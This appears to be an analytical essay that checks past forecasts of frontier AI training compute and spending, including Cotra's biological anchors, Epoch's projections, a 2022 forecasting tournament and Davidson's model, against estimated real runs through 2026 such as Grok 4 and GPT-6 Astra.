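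Their forecast has held up less well. They expected compute to keep growing, but progress to depend more on better algorithms and on models built for particular tasks. They thought coordinating many chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models at the time, had used 4,480 chips. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 much faster chips and still kept utilisation at about 41%.

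Using Kaplan's scaling laws, they also estimated that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9e25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Epoch estimates that the real GPT-4 used about half that much compute. The two figures may be close only by luck, since OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size and Kaplan's laws were a poor guide to how large a model should be.

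Lohn and Musser calculated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 chips running for a year, or about 4e26 FLOP, and cost over $2 billion. They described this as well within the budget of a nation-state. Three and a half years later xAI, a private company, used slightly more compute than that for Grok 4. Lohn and Musser had correctly ruled out growth of 11.5x a year, but a wide range of slower rates remained possible, and companies were willing to pay for one near the top of that range.

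### A projection with a slowdown built in

Later in 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected slower growth in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*. They started from a doubling time of about six months (4x a year) instead of 3.4 months, and repeated Carey's affordability calculation to estimate when growth would slow towards Moore's law, a doubling every 20 months (1.5x a year). Their main scenario, weighted at 75%, put the slowdown about eight years away, in 2030. Two others, weighted at 20% and 5%, put it 12 and 18 years away.

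The change is gradual. In each simulation, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast rate in year *t* is

$$w(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2(R-2022)^2}\right)$$

where *R* is the year of the change. They ran 10,000 simulations and reported the median. For 2025 it was 10^25.90 FLOP, or 7.9e25, and for 2030 it was 10^28.67, or 4.7e28. They called these projections rather than predictions, since they showed only what past trends implied. They had meant them as a substitute for the compute forecast in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who modelled budgets and hardware prices separately.

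Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla gave no figures between 2025 and 2030. In the table below, the later rows assume a straight line on a logarithmic scale between those two years, and "2025" means the start of the year:

| Date | Projected median (FLOP) | Interval (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Median compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 7.9e25 | 2.1e25 to 1.4e26 | Gemini Ultra, 5e25 | 1.6 times too high |
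| July 2025 | 1.5e26 | 2.9e25 to 3.0e26 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 3.3 times too low |
| January 2026 | 2.8e26 | 4.0e25 to 6.4e26 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 1.8 times too low |
| October 2026 | 7.4e26 | 6.5e25 to 2.0e27 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 1.5 times too high |

The projection did well for one made three to four years in advance. Its median was never off by much more than a factor of three, and the record was outside the interval at only one of the four dates. The median was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, mostly because the record rises in jumps while the projection rises smoothly. In October 2026 the record was below the median again because no known run had used more compute than Grok 4.

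The slowdown in the model explains little of the projection's accuracy so far. If the change to slower growth comes in 2030, the formula still gives the fast rate a weight of 0.93 in 2025 and 0.88 in 2026, so comparing the projection with actual compute has mainly tested whether growth would stay a little below 4x a year. The assumption that growth falls back towards Moore's law matters much more by 2030, when the projected range is 5e26 to 3e29 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute had roughly reached the bottom of that range by July 2025.

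## How close did forecasts based on spending come?

Some forecasts came very close and others missed badly. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 5e26 FLOP, which matches Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. In 2022, with more evidence available, a panel of experienced forecasters gave answers implying that the most expensive training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 probably cost more than that in 2025.

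Forecasts based on spending multiply the dollars a developer will spend on its largest run by the FLOP each dollar will buy. Epoch AI does the same in its interactive forecasting model and calls the result "physical FLOP". Errors in the two inputs can cancel, so a compute forecast can be accurate even when both inputs are wrong.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute required from biological comparisons, such as the computing done by a human brain. She then forecast when a developer would be able to pay for it, using these inputs:

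| Input | Cotra's value | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run by 2025 | $1 billion | n/a |
| Doubling time of spending after 2025 | 2.5 years | 1.32x |
| Halving time of compute prices after 2025 | 2.5 years | 1.32x |
| Ceiling on spending | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | n/a |

Cotra's starting price comes from a passage quoted by Rose Hadshar, whose work for the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with other forecasts. Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased run of 2020 was two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's 1.3e23 FLOP and had cost $2 million to $8 million, which implies about 1.3e17 FLOP per dollar. She assumed that a V100 chip rented for about $1 an hour. A V100 can do 4.5e17 FLOP in an hour at its peak 16-bit speed, so her figure corresponds to just under 30% utilisation.

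If prices halved every 2.5 years from 2020, a dollar would buy four times as much by 2025, and a $1 billion run would use

$$10^{9} \times (1.3 \times 10^{17}) \times 2^{5/2.5} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This calculation applies her later halving time to the years before 2025. With a halving time of 3.5 years, which is closer to the recent record she was working from, the result is 3.5e26. But she also expected chips designed specifically for deep learning to bring a one-time sixfold gain within 5 to 10 years, which would raise the result.

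In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She now thought that a $1 billion training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely, but that large companies paid only a third to a half as much for computing as she had assumed. At those lower prices, $1 billion would buy 1.0e27 to 1.6e27 FLOP in 2025.

### What the largest runs cost

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, and estimates depend heavily on which costs an analyst includes. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the value that chips, servers and network equipment lose during a run, then added the cost of electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, or about 28% a year. For a run much shorter than a year, the hardware cost is approximately

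$$\text{hardware cost} \approx \text{value per chip} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times 0.32$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and the value per chip includes its share of the servers and network. On average, the chips themselves account for 44% of the total and energy for 9%.

By this method, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million. Other definitions of cost give very different figures:

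| What the figure counts | Cost for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lost hardware value and energy, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final run (at the average ratio of two to one) | about $80 million |
| Lost hardware value, all of development | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

Epoch has elsewhere put GPT-4's cost at about $50 million. All these estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues give their $40 million estimate a 90% interval of $12 million to $160 million, or 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. They also tested their methods on OPT-175B, a Meta model whose training log recorded an hourly cost that adds up to $1.98 million. Their rental estimate was 25% too low, and their lost-value estimate was 65% too low.

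A similar calculation for Grok 4 gives roughly $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, renting enough H100s to perform Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would cost about $700 million. Hardware depreciation and energy would cost about half that, or $350 million.

### How well Cotra's forecast did

Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy, and the two errors almost cancelled:

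| | Cotra's forecast for 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion | $350 million to $700 million | 1.4 to 2.9 times too high |
| FLOP per dollar | 5.2e17 | 7e17 to 1.4e18 | 1.4 to 2.7 times too low |
| Compute | 5.2e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP | about right |

The result hardly depends on when in 2025 the forecast was due, since Epoch estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February, used 4.6e26 FLOP. Getting the order of magnitude right five years ahead was still an achievement, because the largest known run grew more than a thousandfold from GPT-3. The forecast came closer than that partly by luck, since Cotra's conservative spending setting of $300 million gives 1.6e26 FLOP at the same prices, about a third of the actual figure.

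Cotra's spending forecasts for earlier years were somewhat too high. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $80 million by the end of 2021, which at her prices would have bought about 1.8e25 FLOP. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models known at that time, used only 8.6e23 FLOP. OpenAI reached a level close to her forecast with GPT-4, according to Epoch's estimate, and finished training it in August 2022, only eight months later than her forecast implied. This comparison uses the date training ended rather than the release date in March 2023 because Cotra forecast when developers would complete runs, whether or not they had published the models.

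Her growth rate to 2025 was also reasonable. Spending would have to grow 2.6x to 3.5x a year to go from $2–8 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x, and Epoch AI now reports 3.5x.

Epoch doesn't explain on its trends page how it calculated the 3.5x figure, but the two measurements probably describe different models. Cottier and colleagues used 41 models of all kinds that were among the ten largest at release, up to the end of 2023. The newer figure, combined with cheaper chips, roughly accounts for the 5x annual growth in the compute of frontier language models. Cottier and colleagues also had to estimate the production cost of Google's own chips, which Google doesn't sell. Including these chips lowered the earlier growth rate, which was 3.0x without them.

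Over five years, costs would grow about 80-fold at 2.4x a year and about 525-fold at 3.5x. The lower rate fits better for the record holders alone. Their cost at rental prices grew 2.5x a year, from $80 million for GPT-4 to $700 million for Grok 4.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027 if the trend they found continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, but no known 2024 run cost that much.

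It is too early to judge Cotra's growth rate after 2025. If spending doubles and compute prices halve, both every 2.5 years, compute grows 1.74x a year and reaches about 8e27 FLOP in 2030. At 5x a year from the same starting point, 2030 compute would be almost 200 times higher.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked participants to forecast the computing cost of the most expensive AI experiment as of the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About two-thirds of the experts who answered this question specialised in AI or in existential risk generally. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade one another with written arguments.

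Hadshar also compared their answers with the default settings of Epoch's interactive model from May 2023:

| Forecaster | Cost of largest run | Growth in spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million by end of 2024 | 6.4% to 11% (2024 to 2050) |
| Experts | $60 million by end of 2024 | 5.7% to 19.5% (2024 to 2050) |
| Cotra | $1 billion by 2025 | 32% (after 2025) |
| Epoch's 2023 defaults | $60 million in 2023 | 34% to 91% |

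How far the 2024 median forecasts missed depends on the training run used for comparison. Renting the chips for Llama 3.1 405B at $2 an hour would have cost about $62 million, just above the experts' median and almost twice the superforecasters'. But xAI had probably done most of Grok 3's training by the end of 2024, and renting the chips for its 4.6e26 FLOP would have cost about $650 million. That is 11 times the experts' median and 18 times the superforecasters'.

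The superforecasters' growth rate was a clearer failure. Their median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, so $35 million becomes

$$\$35\ \text{million} \times 2^{26/8.4} \approx \$300\ \text{million}$$

in 2050. Their most aggressive answers, the median of their 95th percentiles, start at $70 million and reach about $1 billion in 2050. Grok 4's cost passed the first figure 25 years early and got at least a third of the way to the second. Epoch's defaults were also too low. Growth of 34% to 91% a year from $60 million in 2023 gives $110 million to $220 million in 2025. Epoch described these settings as extrapolations of past trends, not its staff's considered views.

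Many of the forecasters' arguments that spending would be low relied on the stall in record-setting training runs after 2017. One team wrote that costs had "been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion if OpenAI's old trend had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The forecasters were right that compute had stopped doubling every 3.4 months, but they wrongly assumed that it would then barely grow.

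Others expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to reduce the need for spending, or thought that budget cuts at Meta and Google would limit it. One team wrote, "Maybe the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off". Several pointed to DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had made models too large for their training data, and one inferred that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla and that developers would use less compute. But the finding gave developers no reason to use less compute in total. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

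Participants who gave higher figures argued that rich companies were competing to sell AI products, that AI would earn more as it improved, and that rivalry between the United States and China might lead to a national project. Some followed Cotra's reasoning directly. The competition argument has held up well so far.

The timing partly excuses the forecasters' low estimates for 2024. They submitted their last answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI. There was also little reliable information about GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it during the tournament, and the training probably cost more than the superforecasters' median for 2024, but participants could not have known this. Their forecasts of long-run growth are harder to excuse, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of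 it as computing, and Cotra had published a much higher forecast two years before the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises results for the 38 tournament questions that had resolved, but it gives no outcome for spending. Participants underestimated AI progress on the questions it does report. On average across three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts in the relevant field gave them 24.6%. Across all subjects, neither individual forecasters nor their combined forecasts did better than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue.

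Lower spending forecasts lead to much later predicted dates for advanced AI. When Hadshar entered the superforecasters' figures for current spending, spending growth and algorithmic progress into Epoch's interactive model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input. The superforecasters themselves gave transformative AI an even lower probability than the model produced from their inputs.

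### Davidson's model and its report card

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also published by Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach by letting AI systems speed up AI research. Davidson calculated growth in spending on the largest training run from three growth rates: 3% a year for the world economy, 19% for the share of output spent on computer chips, and about 55% for the share of that computing used in training. Combined, they make spending grow about 1.9x a year. A cap on the training share would slow growth sharply around 2029.

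Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) discusses a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025. Crox compared the inputs with Epoch's data, and Alexander applies most of the results to Cotra as well. The number 3.6x appears twice in the comparison, once for Epoch's measure of training compute and once for the older models' measure of effective compute:

| Growth a year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data |
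|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8x (implied) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is 3.6x divided by 1.3x. On these figures, the older models underestimated yearly growth by a factor of 1.3 for compute and 2.3 for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. Alexander concludes that the forecasters predicted spending and chip prices well, and that their dates for AGI were too late mainly because they underestimated algorithmic progress.

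Alexander also says that Cotra and Davidson ignored the lengthening of training runs, which Crox treated as a separate factor. This criticism does not apply to Cotra's $1 billion figure, which is the cost of the computing used in a run, so a run twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. Run length has to be counted separately only if spending means the price of buying the chips.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it as directly as for a single benchmark.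 If the true rate was 3x a year, this assumption accounts for about 30% of her error on algorithmic progress, and the image-classifier rate for the rest. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, so progress on it was slower than at the frontier.

### Was the main error really about algorithms?

The case is stronger for Cotra than the table shows. Her forecast implied that compute would grow 3.5x to 4.6x a year between 2020 and 2025, well above the 2.8x in the comparison. It was almost right about the level of compute in 2025, so any large error in her forecast of effective compute for that year must have come from her estimate of algorithmic progress.

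The case is weaker for Davidson. The default settings of his interactive model gave growth in effective compute of about 2.5x a year, including about 1.23x from software, so training compute grew only about 2.0x. Epoch's current figure for frontier language models is also higher than the 3.6x in the report card. The choice of figures changes the result considerably:

| Older forecast for compute | Measured growth in compute | Error in compute | Error in algorithms | Algorithms' share of the gap |
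|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x (report card) | 3.6x | 1.3x | 2.3x | 76% |
| 2.8x (report card) | 5x | 1.8x | 2.3x | 59% |
| 2.0x (Davidson's defaults) | 5x | 2.5x | 2.4x | 50% |

If frontier language models are the right comparison, Davidson's forecasts for compute and algorithms were therefore too low by about the same amount.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also much less certain than the growth in compute. The 3x figure covers only pre-training and comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16x to 60x a year. That estimate includes post-training and measures the fall in compute needed to match existing performance, which may be faster than progress at the frontier.

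Some critics think 3x a year is too high because it may credit algorithms with gains that came from training larger models. Crox used 1.5x a year in his conservative scenario for this reason. At 1.7x a year, the report card would show equally large errors in compute and algorithms. The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. The transformer outperforms older network designs at the scale of today's models but not at small scales, so part of its benefit depended on developers spending more on compute.

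Faster growth also explains only part of the change in Davidson's date. Alexander writes that the model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But when Crox updated only the growth rates, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He got the rest of the change by lowering the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. He based this on a judgement that AI systems in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Records of spending and training compute can't confirm that judgement.

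## Has growth slowed since GPT-4?

Growth had hardly slowed by July 2025. The record for training compute grew about 4.0x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, compared with 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nobody has confirmed a larger run since, although OpenAI probably carried one out in 2026. For over two years after GPT-4, the compute used for the best-performing models grew much more slowly than the record, because developers found ways to improve their models with less compute.

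### The record runs since GPT-4

The table compares the largest known runs with two trend lines that start from GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP in March 2023. One line grows 4x a year and the other 5x, the range Epoch recommended as a baseline in 2024. The confidence ratings are based on the evidence for each estimate and are not Epoch's.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | 4x line | 5x line | Confidence |
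|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5e25 | 5.7e25 | 6.7e25 | Low: no figure from Google |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 2.9e26 | 4.4e26 | Moderate: fits the size of xAI's cluster |
| GPT-4.5 (not a record) | February 2025 | 6.4e25 or 2.1e26 | 2.9e26 | 4.4e26 | Low: Epoch has published both figures |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 5.1e26 | 8.5e26 | Low: other estimates run from 1e26 to 1e27 |
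| No larger run confirmed | September 2026 | 5e26 | 2.6e27 | 5.6e27 | n/a |

Grok 3 was slightly above the 5x line, and Grok 4 was almost exactly on the 4x line. The last row comes from a September 2026 summary in which Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If no developer had completed a larger run by then, growth since GPT-4 would have fallen to 2.5x a year.

The estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 is plausible given the hardware. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in early September 2024. A training run started then at 40% utilisation would have reached that total in about 135 days, in mid-January, a month before the release.

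For GPT-4.5, the hardware evidence favours the higher figure. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Values near the middle of both ranges give

$$63{,}000 \times (122 \times 86{,}400) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{26}$$

or 2.0e26 at 30% utilisation. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, utilisation would have to be only about 21% to give 6.4e25. If 2.1e26 is right, OpenAI's largest run grew about tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, or 3.4x a year. OpenAI was already behind the trend before GPT-5, and xAI's runs kept the record close to it.

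These growth rates depend heavily on the estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 used twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, growth to Grok 4 was 3.0x a year, and if it used half as much, growth was 5.3x. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Since an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, those chips would have performed roughly 2e25 FLOP at a third of their peak speed. The leak may well be one of the reports behind Epoch's estimate, so it is not independent confirmation.

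Measuring by release date also makes growth look faster. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until about seven months later. If xAI finished training Grok 3 in January 2025, training compute grew about 3.7x a year between the two models measured by the date training ended, compared with 5.1x measured by release date.

By September 2026, 14 months had passed without a confirmed new record, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown. An equally long gap separated Gemini Ultra and Grok 3, and then the record jumped ninefold. A chart of the record cannot show whether developers have stopped scaling or stopped disclosing how much compute they use. Poleg plots the record from Epoch's database in *Frontier training compute* and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change.

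### Guesses about Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may have used more compute than Grok 4. Outsiders have guessed about 1e27 to 1.3e27 FLOP, but one of them later lowered his guess to 5e26. They assumed how many chips Anthropic could spare for pre-training and had no direct information about the run:

| Assumption | Higher guess | Lower guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium 2 (Amazon's AI chip) | A third of a site with about 500,000 Trainium 2 |
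| Length of run | 3 months | 3 months |
| Number format | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Result | 1.3e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |

In April 2026, the trend line for 4x annual growth reaches 1.4e27 FLOP and the line for 5x reaches 2.9e27. The higher guess for Mythos's training compute is just under the 4x line, while the lower one would be about equal to Grok 4's. Both guesses depend on the faster 8-bit format.

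The assumed numbers of chips are plausible. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025. The two guesses would have required about 17% and 9% of that capacity for three months. But the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic used its chips this way, so the guesses shouldn't count as data points in a test of the trend.

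### Why the best models fell behind the largest ones

For two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples. That means compute grew by at most about 1.6x a year, close to the pace of Moore's law. Growth of 5x a year would have raised it 56-fold over the same period.

GPT-5 is the clearest case. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number version, so people expected a much larger model. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so another 100-fold increase would have required growth of 6.7x a year, faster than the general trend. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a model of about 1e27 FLOP. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

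Epoch AI attributes this mainly to better returns from post-training. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost only another $4 million. Epoch thinks that, with the reasoning methods of late 2024, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training.

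This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that post-training a large model requires many experiments. The model has to attempt tasks over and over, and each attempt takes more time and compute when the model is larger. OpenAI also needed good training tasks and data, which take time to prepare. It could have waited until it had enough of both, but Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

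GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. If so, OpenAI had direct evidence that more pre-training alone would not be enough to catch up.

The cost of serving customers may also have mattered, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI thinks this mattered less, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one. Epoch inferred all of these motives from outside the company.

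Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training, and OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. It would have had to commit close to half of them for three months while also serving customers and running experiments. According to Transformer, only xAI's Colossus was thought to be large enough for such a run at a single site, so other companies would have had to spread the work over several data centres, which is less efficient.

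xAI did put its chips into large runs, but Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, whose 2022 report with Musser had predicted the end of the 3.4-month doubling, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improved training methods its rivals had developed through experiments.

### How long post-training could stay cheap

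Post-training was a bargain only while it used a small part of a model's total compute. At the old ratio of 1 to 100, a developer could triple post-training almost for free:

| Post-training compared with pre-training | Post-training's share of the total | Increase in total compute if post-training triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 18% |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute and pre-training stayed constant, it would match pre-training after eight months. From then on, the supply of chips would limit growth in post-training, just as it limits growth in pre-training. In September 2025 Epoch therefore expected the rapid growth to last little more than another year.

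The share of training compute that goes to post-training is uncertain. For its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that post-training the company's first reasoning models, the o-series, took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on. At the top of that range, post-training would already be a significant part of the total. OpenAI has not published the split between pre-training and post-training for GPT-5.

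Total training compute includes both pre-training and post-training, so a shift from one to the other doesn't by itself slow its growth. Growth slowed among leading models during the transition because developers got large gains from post-training while it still used very little compute. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, scaling up either stage to improve a model raises the total substantially.

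### Did GPT-6 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, almost certainly used more training compute than the company's earlier models, as Epoch had predicted in September 2025. OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

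OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute that was. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman repeated the number of GPUs but would not discuss the model's architecture. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, notes that OpenAI has not revealed the number of parameters either, so outsiders cannot count the operations and have to estimate the compute from the hardware.

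PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) gives 100,000 GPUs in the headline but describes them as server racks in the text. Each rack, an Nvidia NVLink72 system, holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million. That is far more than OpenAI had, and both OpenAI and Brockman refer to GPUs.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Each can do about 2.5e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% utilisation, they would pass GPT-4.5's 2.1e26 FLOP in 24 days and Grok 4's 5e26 in 58 days. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, so the table shows two possible lengths:

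| Assumed run on 100,000 GPUs at 40% utilisation | Compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit | 7.8e26 | 2.8x |
| 90 days, 8-bit | 1.6e27 | 3.5x |
| 180 days, 16-bit | 1.6e27 | 3.5x |
| 180 days, 8-bit | 3.1e27 | 4.2x |

Three of the four results are below the 4x trend line, which reaches 2.6e27 in September 2026, and all four are below the 5x line. The number of GPUs could be well above 100,000, which would raise all the results. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. To estimate the cost of Chinese models, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training. If half of Astra's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, average utilisation would be 25%, and passing Grok 4 with 16-bit numbers would take about 93 days.

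Astra probably set a new record, since 93 days is not unusually long for a frontier run. But it is unlikely to have caught up with growth of 5x a year, because even six months of training with 8-bit numbers on 100,000 GPUs would have provided little more than half the compute needed.

Astra's total also depends on whether an analyst counts the compute used by the models that helped supervise its training. Axios reports that OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. The number of GPUs doesn't show whether OpenAI included the compute for those models.

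### Total compute kept growing

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold, or 4.1x a year. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 in the first year, and to 1.74 million in the second. Epoch based these estimates on OpenAI's own figures for electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

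This growth didn't lead to larger final runs in 2025. Epoch estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025, with the rest going to customers. If these shares also applied to the chips it had at the end of each year, OpenAI's capacity for research and development roughly tripled in the year it released GPT-5. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

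Epoch AI has broken down OpenAI's 2024 spending:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The total for research and development also depends on how many years OpenAI spread the cost of some research compute over. OpenAI reported $1 billion as the 2024 portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. If OpenAI used four years, research and development came to $7 billion, and the final runs were an even smaller share of it.

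Denain and Wu suggest that leading companies spend so much on experiments because they have many possible research directions and don't know which will work at scale. Companies further behind can copy what worked, so they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax devotes a larger share to final runs, which seems to fit this explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%.

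A comparison of developers shows how weakly the largest run is related to total capacity. The capacity estimates in this table come from Epoch AI, and the last column gives the largest run with a published estimate:

| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Largest estimated run by then (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | GPT-4.5, 2.1e26 |
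| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Gemini Ultra, 5e25 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Claude Opus 4, 1.5e26 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5e25 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Grok 4, 5e26 |

SpaceXAI had the least capacity but the largest known training run. The table may understate Google's largest run, because Epoch has no compute figure for later models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have used much more than Gemini Ultra. Even so, how a company divides its chips matters as much as how many it has. Growth in record training compute held up through 2025 because one company with comparatively few chips put many of them into single runs.

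### A pause or a lasting shift?

Pre-training may only have paused. Transformer argues that two temporary conditions held it back: companies hadn't yet built large enough data centres, and they had cheaper ways to improve their models. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pre-training was "waiting for reasoning to catch up", meaning that companies would return to it once post-training stopped giving unusually cheap gains.

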